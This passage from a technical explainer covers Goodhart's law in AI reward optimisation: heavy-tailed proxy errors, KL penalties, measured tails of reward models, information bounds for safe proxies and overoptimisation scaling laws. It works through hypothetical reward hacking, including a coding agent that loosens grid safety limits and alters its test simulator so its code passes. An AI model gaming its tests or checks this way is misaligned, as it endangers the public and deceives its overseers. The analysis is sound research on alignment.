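| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Rises to one | Keeps rising |
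| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Turns negative | Rises, then falls |

The first row shows that further selection can still help under weak Goodhart. In the normal example with variances of 1 and 4, the correlation between score and value is 0.45 across all options but only about 0.09 among the top one in a million, so the score is little help in ranking those top options against one another. Yet their average value is 2.2, compared with 0 for the whole set, and a stricter cut would raise it further.

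Under a power law, the correlation turns negative because options that need a larger error to pass the threshold overshoot it by more on average. With the 1/*x*³ tail, errors that exceed some level average 1.5 times that level. At a threshold of 10, a worthless option needs an error of at least 10, so the worthless options that pass score 15 on average. A good option, with a value of 1, needs an error of only 9, so the good options that pass have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. Among the options that pass, a higher score is therefore a sign of a worse option. Exponential errors overshoot by the same amount on average whatever the threshold, so the correlation is zero.

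El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the power-law case with a bounded goal. If the proxy and the goal have an overall correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than roughly √(ρ⁻² − 1) may do harm. That limit is about the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict in other cases. In one example where the goal also follows a power law, the rule puts the limit at the top one in 256, but the harm starts only at around the top one in four million.

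El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system in which heavy-tailed error seems to come from a feedback loop. Users' tastes drift towards what the system has already shown them, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score is 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score has a true score of only 986. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems.

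### Errors that depend on the true value

The reassuring results for light tails depend on the error being independent of *V*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this with a small change to the normal example. The error still has variance 4 when *V* lies between −1 and 1, but is zero for every other option. The new proxy is never biased and never noisier than the old one, and it equals *V* for the best options.

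| Proxy score | Average *V*, independent error | Average *V*, error only between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 20 | just under 1 |

An option can now score 10 either because it is really worth 10 or because it is mediocre and has an error of 9 or more. A true value of 10 is a 10-standard-deviation event, with a chance of less than one in 10²³, while an error of 9 or more has a chance of about three in a million. Almost every option that scores 10 is therefore mediocre. In the original example, very good options could reach the top with the help of their own favourable errors. Now the proxy scores them accurately, so overrated mediocre options rank above them.

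Kwa and colleagues say the average *V* approaches zero, but it approaches 1. An option worth 1 needs a smaller error than an option worth −1 to reach the same score, and with a normal tail this advantage grows as the scores rise. The average would approach zero if the error were heavy-tailed. Their main point still holds, because the true value stops growing either way.

If the error depends on the goal, optimising the proxy can also cause a net loss, which is impossible when the two are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the proxy is unbiased and its error has the same variance at every level of the goal, but the error has a thicker tail for worse outcomes. For an outcome worth 0, the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*⁴, and for one worth −9 it falls as 1/*x*³·¹. Each tenfold increase in the size of the error therefore makes the outcome worth −9 about eight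 times more common relative to the one worth 0. As selection on the proxy tightens, the average value of the goal falls without limit.

The rule that lighter-tailed errors are safer can fail when the error and the goal are not independent. In one example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large errors occur mainly where the goal is small. The average goal among cases with extreme proxy scores falls towards zero, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a large error is then stronger evidence that the goal is small.

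### Why a KL penalty does not help against heavy tails

Developers use the KL penalty in preference training to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy. In that case, for any reward target, however high, and any limit on divergence from the base policy, however small, some policy meets both.

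To construct such a policy, pick a very high reward *t* and copy the base policy almost all of the time, but raise the chance of answers with a reward above *t* to *c*/*t*. These answers add at least about *c* to the average reward. The divergence is at most roughly

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{1}{P(\text{reward} > t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* increases.

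With the 1/*x*³ tail, for example, a policy can raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This adds about 15 to the average reward and takes 0.15 nats of KL divergence. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but takes only 0.0003 nats. Under a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the same approach requires more divergence as the target reward rises. Adding 1 to the average by producing rewards of 10 a tenth of the time takes about 5 nats, while producing rewards of 100 a hundredth of the time takes about 50.

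Kwa and colleagues also show that if the true value is light-tailed, a small divergence can change its average only slightly. A policy of this kind therefore has an enormous proxy score but roughly the same true value as the original policy. Neither proof assumes that value and error are independent. They need that assumption only for their reassuring result, that the true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided value and error are both light-tailed and value has no upper limit.

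The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together, which might let the true value grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. They argue that once the average reward is large, a policy trained this way gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

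*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the result, originally said it was impossible to distinguish such a policy from the base policy by watching its actions. A reader objected that the policy must encounter the extreme rewards during training to learn from them, so developers could spot them as outliers. Kwa accepted this and changed "impossible" to "difficult". He still worried that future training methods might let a system learn from situations that developers never see.

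As a remedy, the post suggests either keeping the reward within fixed limits or limiting how much more likely any action can become. Fixed limits can introduce their own errors. For example, if developers clip the reward of a trading system, the system receives the same penalty for a very large loss as for a loss at the limit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. They trained a small language model on reward scores made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. A stronger reward model not used in training scored the results. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed as training moved the model further from its starting point.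 With Rényi penalties, they rose and levelled off.

Raising scores to a power in this way leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-*n* would choose the same answers either way. The collapse under the KL penalty must therefore come from the scale of the rewards, which developers can change without collecting new human judgements. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a Rényi penalty limits how far the proxy reward can rise, for tails somewhat heavier than exponential but not for power laws. The theorem does not guarantee that the true value rises.

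### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. They compared the scores with a normal distribution and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how slowly the distribution's tail shrinks. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

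Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 above the average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward while diverging from the chat model by more than 13 nats. They concluded that current reward models are consistent with light-tailed error. They acknowledged that they had measured the tails of the reward rather than of the error, and had searched only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

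Later measurements on ordinary text mostly agree:

- *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that, for a single prompt, the scores from each of three reward models form two overlapping normal distributions.
- *BEACON* (2025) found roughly normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, with occasional outliers that were mostly low. These outliers matter less here, because optimisation looks for high scores.
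- *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) used a more recent reward model to score answers to competition mathematics problems. The distributions were lopsided and often had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely fitted a normal tail.

Zhang and colleagues agree that scores from widely used open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a model to search for outputs that exploit a reward model's weaknesses, the scores became heavy-tailed under a KL penalty. Measuring the tail on the base policy's answers may therefore not show how heavy it is on the answers a strong optimiser finds.

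The estimates are also uncertain. The Hill estimator requires a choice of how many top scores to use. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which applies it to one prompt at a time, warns that using too many brings in scores from the middle of the distribution and biases the result. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard tail distribution or check whether its parameters stayed stable. A sample of 30,000 also gives little information about events rarer than one in 30,000. Choosing the best of 30,000 answers corresponds to about 9.3 nats, and reinforcement learning can go further than that.

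Gao and colleagues found that optimising a reward model eventually lowers the true score, which should not happen with light-tailed, independent error. Kwa and colleagues think the score most likely falls because error and value are not independent. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

Recent data support the first explanation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. The problems had checkable answers, so the true value was known. Correct answers scored higher on average, but with most of the reward models, the scores of incorrect answers varied more.

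A difference in spread can cause a net loss even when every tail is normal. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. Scores for correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while scores for incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Among answers that score above 1, 66% are correct. Above 3 the share is back to 50%, and above 5 it is 7%. Finding light tails in a reward model is therefore not enough to show it is safe to optimise. A developer also needs to know whether the errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones.

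The true score may not be normally distributed either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a fixed "gold" reward model, standing in for the true objective, to score 8,192 answers to each of several prompts. For all four prompts it examined closely, the scores had a longer tail on the low side than the high side.

### Is independence ever plausible?

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* praised its use of mathematics but found it implausible that value and error would be independent. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different conditions, as in the extremal mechanism. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world that contains far more artificial faces than human ones. A good judge can normally tell whether a research proposal is sound, but perhaps not if the proposal is superhumanly manipulative.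 The reviewer did not expect such errors to behave like random noise.

Thomas and Kwa had already conceded in the post that real errors violate the independence assumption. They expect more ambitious plans to vary more in value and to be harder to judge, so larger errors would come with higher stakes. Dependence can also help, since a formal proof may be both valuable and easy to check. They still think optimising an imperfect proxy is "sometimes fine and sometimes doomed", depending on the distribution. They also think anyone who plans to select on ratings should be able to give a reason to expect success, such as light-tailed errors, a helpful difference between training and selection, or dependence that works in the plan's favour.

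Their later theorem about the KL penalty proves the pessimistic half of the argument without assuming independence, but the optimistic half still needs that assumption. In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, Kwa called the assumption "pretty unrealistic" and said that there was no obvious way to weaken it. One reader concluded that without it the theory predicts almost nothing. Kwa expected errors to be heavy-tailed in most cases, and heavier-tailed than true value. The result of strong optimisation would then depend mostly on how good the most overrated outcomes are, and he saw little reason to expect them to be good. He therefore opposed training AI systems to maximise a fixed reward of this kind, but thought that errors might stay smaller than true value if the reward model were as capable as the system in training and developers kept updating it with new data.

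## How much information would a fixed proxy need to be safe?

Kwa opposed maximising a fixed reward because he expected its errors to be heavy-tailed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about the tails of the errors. They calculate how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Under their assumptions the amount can be enormous, but it depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

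### Competence as the source of danger

The paper's main example is an AI agent that writes code for a system where mistakes can cause blackouts. An outcome is the whole record of what the agent observes after deployment, including requests for code, incoming data and test logs. The true reward gives each outcome a number no greater than 1. The environment determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. Events happen in a fixed order.

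1. The designer writes a proxy that scores every outcome, without knowing in detail how the environment works.
2. The agent learns exactly how the environment works.
3. The agent adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy score, and nobody changes the proxy afterwards.

The objective is "consequentialist" because it scores only outcomes, not the agent's conduct.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two reference values. The *contemporary value* is the average true reward of the best policy someone could choose using only general prior knowledge. The *primordial value* is the average true reward when a fully competent agent maximises a goal chosen without any information about the true reward. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two values. Catastrophic performance is therefore always worse than the contemporary value, but how much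 worse depends on the threshold.

The contemporary value can be much higher than the primordial value. For example, suppose that 1% of attainable outcomes are good (worth 1) and the rest are worth 0, but that 90% of policies lead to a good outcome because people have arranged the world so that ordinary behaviour mostly turns out fine. An agent that picks a policy at random scores 0.9 on average. An agent with an unrelated goal picks the outcome it likes best and then finds a policy that leads there. It scores only 0.01 on average, because its ability to reach the outcome it chooses removes the benefit of how people have arranged the world.

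The coding agent illustrates the same point. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. But suppose it is highly capable, and its proxy rewards few outages and good results on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. So the agent loosens the limits and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

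### A minimum number of bits

The paper's first theorem gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, the same measure that Wentworth used for radio leaks. Let *T* be the threshold, *b* a baseline term and *a* the attainability of the most attainable outcome. A proxy that reaches the threshold must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[\,T\log_2\frac{T}{b}+(1-T)\log_2\frac{1-T}{1-b}\,\right]\ \text{bits}$$

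The expression in brackets is a KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities *T* and *b*. It measures how far the proxy has to lift performance above what an unrelated goal would achieve. The baseline *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under such a goal. If no outcome has a negative reward, *b* can be the primordial value alone, by a sharper result in the paper's appendix.

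An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. It matters because the designer has to write the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be available. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely environments, and each outcome is attainable in only one of them. A proxy that identifies a good outcome in one environment is no help in the other 999, so the designer has to specify a good outcome for each environment, which takes 1,000 times as many bits as specifying one.

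With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, each entry costs about 2.33 bits:

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33$$

If 1% of outcomes are good, picking a good one with certainty would take log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The bound is lower because the proxy only has to succeed about half the time. The proxy needs at least 2,300 bits when attainability is one in a thousand, and at least 2.3 billion when it is one in a billion.

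| Baseline term | Bits per entry | Attainability 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 7 | 740 | 740 million |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 23 | 2,300 | 2.3 billion |
| 0.000001 | 8.97 | 90 | 9,000 | 9 billion |

All the numbers in the table are assumptions. Making the baseline term 10,000 times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.000001, raises the requirement less than fourfold, whereas making attainability a million times smaller raises it a millionfold. Using the theorem to predict a catastrophe therefore requires at least a rough estimate of attainability, but Marklund and colleagues only suggest that it might be one in millions or billions.

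The theorem gives only a necessary amount of information. A proxy with billions of bits about the true reward can still fail if they are the wrong bits. The standard of safety is also lenient, because performance is an average over everything the designer is uncertain about. A proxy that leads to a perfect outcome half the time and a worthless one the other half meets a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increases the information required per entry from 2.33 to 5.5 bits.

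### How much information is too much?

Marklund and colleagues prove that mutual information is a fair measure of the designer's work. If the designer sends the agent a fixed-length message, it must have at least as many bits as the bound requires. Letting the length vary saves only about 13 bits out of 2,300.

Whether 2.3 billion bits is too much depends on where the information comes from. Storage is no obstacle at this scale, since the information would fit in about 290 megabytes and a reward model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has room for almost 50 times as much. But a comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so a proxy trained only on comparisons would need at least 2.3 billion of them. Reward models usually start from a language model already trained on a huge amount of human writing, which also contains information about what people value. How much of that information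 ends up in the proxy is unknown.

Marklund and colleagues' own estimate for the coding agent is far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. They conclude that a safe proxy would require millions or billions of terabytes.

The first part of this estimate is doubtful. The number of bits the theorem requires to pick out a good outcome depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. If 1% of outcomes are good, 6.6 bits are enough to identify one, even if each is a terabyte long. The requirement reaches a terabyte only if good outcomes are about as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. They might be that rare among all possible strings of data, nearly all of which are gibberish, but the baseline term concerns the outcomes that a competent agent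 with an unrelated goal would bring about, and real users' requests and test logs are not random strings. If one in a million of those outcomes is good and the rest are worthless, the requirement is about 9 bits per entry. The argument for an astronomical requirement then depends almost entirely on low attainability.

### If judgements generalise

The first theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Even if a designer has established that a blackout on Monday is bad, the proxy still needs separate information about a blackout on Tuesday. Real people and reward models constantly generalise from one outcome to others, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a limitation.

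Their second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into categories, each containing only outcomes with the same true reward. The proxy can generalise perfectly within a category but not at all between categories. The formula stays the same, except that *a* becomes the attainability of the most attainable category, meaning the chance that a capable agent could bring about some outcome in it.

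Generalisation therefore helps only if categories are easier to attain than single outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that they may not be. If similar outcomes are nearly always attainable or unattainable together, a category is no easier to attain than any one of its members, and generalisation does not reduce the information the proxy needs.

The opposite assumption gives a very different answer. Suppose a category contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with a chance of one in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is

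$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

and the requirement falls from 2,300 bits to fewer than 4. The same happens with a billion outcomes that each have a one-in-a-billion chance. If one way of keeping the lights on is blocked, an engineer can usually find another, and many human goals seem to be like this. On the other hand, a category as broad as "the lights stay on" includes some terrible outcomes, including the one in which the agent has disabled the safety limits and nothing has gone wrong yet. Narrower categories would keep these apart, but they would also be harder to attain. The second theorem shows how much depends on this trade-off, but it does not settle where real tasks fall.

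Both theorems also assume that which outcomes are attainable is independent of which ones are good. This is unlikely to be true of the world an AI system would operate in, because people have spent centuries making the things they value easier to obtain. In the paper's model, human effort can affect which policies lead to good outcomes, but not which outcomes are attainable.

### Information that a learner misreads

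A proxy can also go badly wrong when people have supplied plenty of information. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a proxy that treats a means as an end. An agent waits in an ordinary state and occasionally gets the chance to pass through an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1, and then collect a large reward.

Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the reward is 20. Repeating the cycle earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except that it scores the intermediate state at +1 instead of −1, because people were pleased to see the agent get there. On the proxy, repeating the cycle earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

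This kind of mistake has occurred in training on human choices. Van Roy cites an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People preferred clips in which the player was making progress, and the trained agent got stuck at the top of the ladder. More comparisons of the same kind might not have helped, because the learning method assumed that people judged each clip only by the rewards within it, not by where it was leading. Marklund and Van Roy have proposed a method that learns the two separately, so this particular failure could be corrected once someone had noticed it.

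### Bad proxies that exist and bad proxies that are likely

In a related result, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite set of possible states of the world and a training process that guarantees the proxy is wrong about no more than a certain share of them. If people regard no state as perfect, a proxy that meets this guarantee can still be catastrophic whenever the guarantee allows an error about even one state.

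This is because, as with the million outcomes, one large overestimate is enough to make a maximiser go wrong. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. The proxy is right about three of the four settings but gives its top score to the fourth, which makes two trains crash.

The result is less bleak if people regard many states as perfect. If 10,000 states out of a million have the highest possible value, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about at least 10,001 states, because it must underrate every perfect state and overrate a terrible one. In either case, the theorem shows only that a catastrophic proxy could pass the test, not how likely training is to produce one.

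Marklund and colleagues' bound is harder to dismiss as a worst case, because it applies to every proxy that has too little information and limits how well such a proxy can perform on average. But it relies on much stronger assumptions about outcomes.

Both results concern an agent that optimises without limit, and both papers recommend limiting the optimisation. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If a proxy overrates one disastrous option among a million, a quantilizer that chooses evenly from the top 1% has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it.

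### Goldilocks' Law

The third theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law", supports the view that Goodhart's law only limits how far a proxy can be optimised. It shows that, with some limited amount of optimisation pressure, optimising even a proxy with very little information can produce better results than following an uninformed policy.

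The best uninformed policies are those that tie for the highest expected true reward before anyone knows the environment. The agent starts by choosing among these with equal probability, then maximises the same KL-penalised objective as in preference training, with λ in place of 1/β, so a larger λ means more optimisation pressure.

The theorem shows that for any information budget above zero, there is a proxy within the budget and a λ above zero for which the agent's average true reward exceeds the contemporary value. The only condition on the starting policies is that they sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be.

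The proof constructs such a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding random noise. Shrinking η can make the proxy's information about the true reward arbitrarily small. The noise favours no policy on average, so the first small increase in optimisation pressure changes the average true reward only through the scaled true reward. The average true reward therefore begins to rise at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies.

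That rate can be tiny, for example 0.0004 per unit of λ when η is 0.01 and the starting policies have a standard deviation of 0.2 in true value. The theorem doesn't establish how long the rise continues, how large the gain becomes or how a designer could find the right λ. The noise in the constructed proxy is also independent of the true reward. Kwa conceded that this assumption, which his own model shares, is unrealistic for a learned reward model.

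The penalty also limits what the theorem can show, because any policy outside the starting set incurs an infinite penalty and the agent never leaves that set, however large λ becomes. If the set contains only one policy, the agent must keep it. Goldilocks' Law therefore shows that useful optimisation with a poor proxy is possible. This refutes the claim that fixed proxies are worthless, but does not show that they are worth much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, which uses a similar set-up, treats the amount of preference data and the distance from the base policy as separate budgets.

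### A revised definition of catastrophe

In a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reconsider what a catastrophe should be measured against. An early version of their first paper measured it against the performance of a maximally competent agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences, as the primordial value does. They now call that definition problematic because it depends on what such an agent would be likely to achieve in the environment, which is not obvious.

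Their new definition uses two other reference values. The *baseline value* is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and that a very short computer program can describe. In the building game Minecraft, for example, such a course of events might produce a world filled with random blocks or only air. That world contains none of the city a player has spent years building, but nothing in it is designed to horrify the player. Performance is catastrophic to degree η (a different quantity from the η in the last theorem) if it has fallen at least that fraction of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. A robot that breaks a vase causes a loss, but hardly a catastrophe, because performance falls only slightly below the baseline.

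This scale separates minor losses from major ones more precisely than the five outcomes at the start, but it counts lost progress as well as destruction. In Marklund and colleagues' small grid world example, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of that comes from the good state people have already reached, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that did no damage but stopped all further improvement would score 4.1, which is 47% of the way from the baseline to a full catastrophe.

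Although the new definition doesn't require knowing what a competent agent with the wrong goal would do, predicting that an AI system will cause a catastrophe does, and the bound in the first paper still needs a value for *b*.

### Fixed objectives and deployed systems

Marklund and colleagues accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. Once someone notices the coding agent tampering with safety limits, the designer can penalise the tampering. They argue that any particular failure can be avoided, but that there are too many possible failures to rule them all out in advance. Their argument therefore applies to objectives that nobody revises.

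Marklund and colleagues also claim that their results apply to any objective that modern AI companies produce. This may be true, but it is less clear that the results apply to the systems those companies deploy. As they note in their conclusion, developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly maximise anything. Some researchers worry that such a system might still behave as if it were maximising an objective. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when these systems are safe to future work.

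They also leave open whether continual updating of the objective can prevent a catastrophe. A designer who can respond as the agent acts needs to plan only for the environment the agent is in. In the example with 1,000 environments, this would cut the requirement from 2,300 bits to about 2.33, provided the designer can supply those bits before the agent does something irreversible. Van Roy makes the same case with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The wish would have been harmless if the genie had first checked whether he meant his food as well.

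## Where does the turning point lie in experiments?

Goldilocks' Law shows that some amount of optimisation against a weak proxy can help, but not how much. To find out how much, researchers need a true score they can measure many thousands of times, and human judgement is too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a model, and much of the later work copies their method.

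### A model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following instructions, and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-*n* and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

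The gold model makes the true score easy to estimate, but it can be wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Results for a single question can be this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

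### Two curves and their peaks

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let the base policy's gold score be zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The second formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it probably doesn't hold for very small amounts of optimisation pressure.

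The turning point is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is α − 2β*d*, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β log *d* − β. Solving for *d* gives the first row of the table, and the other rows follow by substitution.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Turning point, *d*\* | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score there | α²/4β | β*d*\* |
| Whole gain lost at | 2*d*\* | about 2.7*d*\* |
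| The same point in KL divergence | 4 times the turning point | about 7.4 times the turning point |

(A caption in the paper calls α/2β the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*n*. The gold score peaks at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers. If the formula holds that far, best-of-*n* is very unlikely to cause a net loss here, because nobody would draw so many answers. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, since each training step starts from where the last one ended.

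Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the formula accurately predicted the new gold scores. This is good evidence that, at least in this set-up, a developer can extrapolate the curve somewhat beyond the data.

It is weaker evidence about what happens much further out. When β is above zero, both formulas eventually fall below the starting score, and neither can level off. A developer therefore can't use a fit to data around the peak to predict whether the decline will stop before it erases the whole gain.

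The choice between the two formulas is also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but the best-of-*n* formula, a quadratic in *d*, fitted about as well. If the score peaks at 10 nats, the whole gain disappears at 40 nats under the best-of-*n* formula and at 74 under the reinforcement learning formula.

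The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reads Gao and colleagues as showing that the gap between proxy and true reward grows predictably, and takes this to support the idea that reward hacking is a structural instability. But the formulas describe only the gold score. Gao and colleagues also tried to model the proxy score and found no satisfactory fit. The fall in the gold score matters more than the widening gap, because the gap would also widen if the gold score were still rising but more slowly than the proxy score.

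### What moves the peak

Larger proxies can be optimised further before the true score peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β shrinks smoothly as the reward model grows, roughly with the logarithm of its size. For reinforcement learning, α is nearly the same at every size, so the change in β determines how the peak moves. Because β is inside an exponential, a small reduction in β can move the peak a long way. With α at 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79.

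More comparisons also raise the gold score and reduce overoptimisation, although α and β follow no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

The size of the language model made little difference to where the turning point lay. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Only two sizes were tested, so this is suggestive at best.

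Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not raise the peak gold score either. At any given distance from the base policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### How much a given amount of data can buy

The missing trend for data is the subject of *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a paper from September 2026 by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias. They ask how much true reward a developer can gain from *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats. Their answer is that the attainable gain grows roughly as

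$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

so whichever of the two is scarcer sets the limit.

The derivation treats the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It combines two limits.

1. A policy that stays within *K* nats of a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2*K*).
2. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. If each has a chance *p* of being a suitable answer to a new prompt, about 2*pM* of them are available for that prompt. The data say nothing about any other answer, so choosing one yields only the average value. The expected best of *N* normal draws is at most σ√(2 log *N*) above the mean, and the same reasoning limits the gain here to σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

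For example, if *p* is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons, the second limit is about 4.2σ. The first limit reaches the same level at 8.7 nats, and any budget beyond that is wasted.

The limits explain why the gain stops growing, but not why it later falls. In the constructions that show the limits are nearly attainable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's value given the comparisons. Such a proxy's scores are correct on average for the answers it selects, so giving its optimiser a larger budget can never lower the expected true reward. If a learned reward model has a turning point, it is because its estimates are worse than the best its data allow.

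To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached at any *n* they tried, up to 8,192 (about 8 nats).

They also tried tilting, which reweights the same 8,192 answers so that a higher proxy score makes an answer exponentially more likely. Tilting is an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Some proxies were trained on noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the clean ones.

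The table gives the share of variation in peak gold score that each formula explains in four of the ten settings. Each formula has a fitted intercept and slope.

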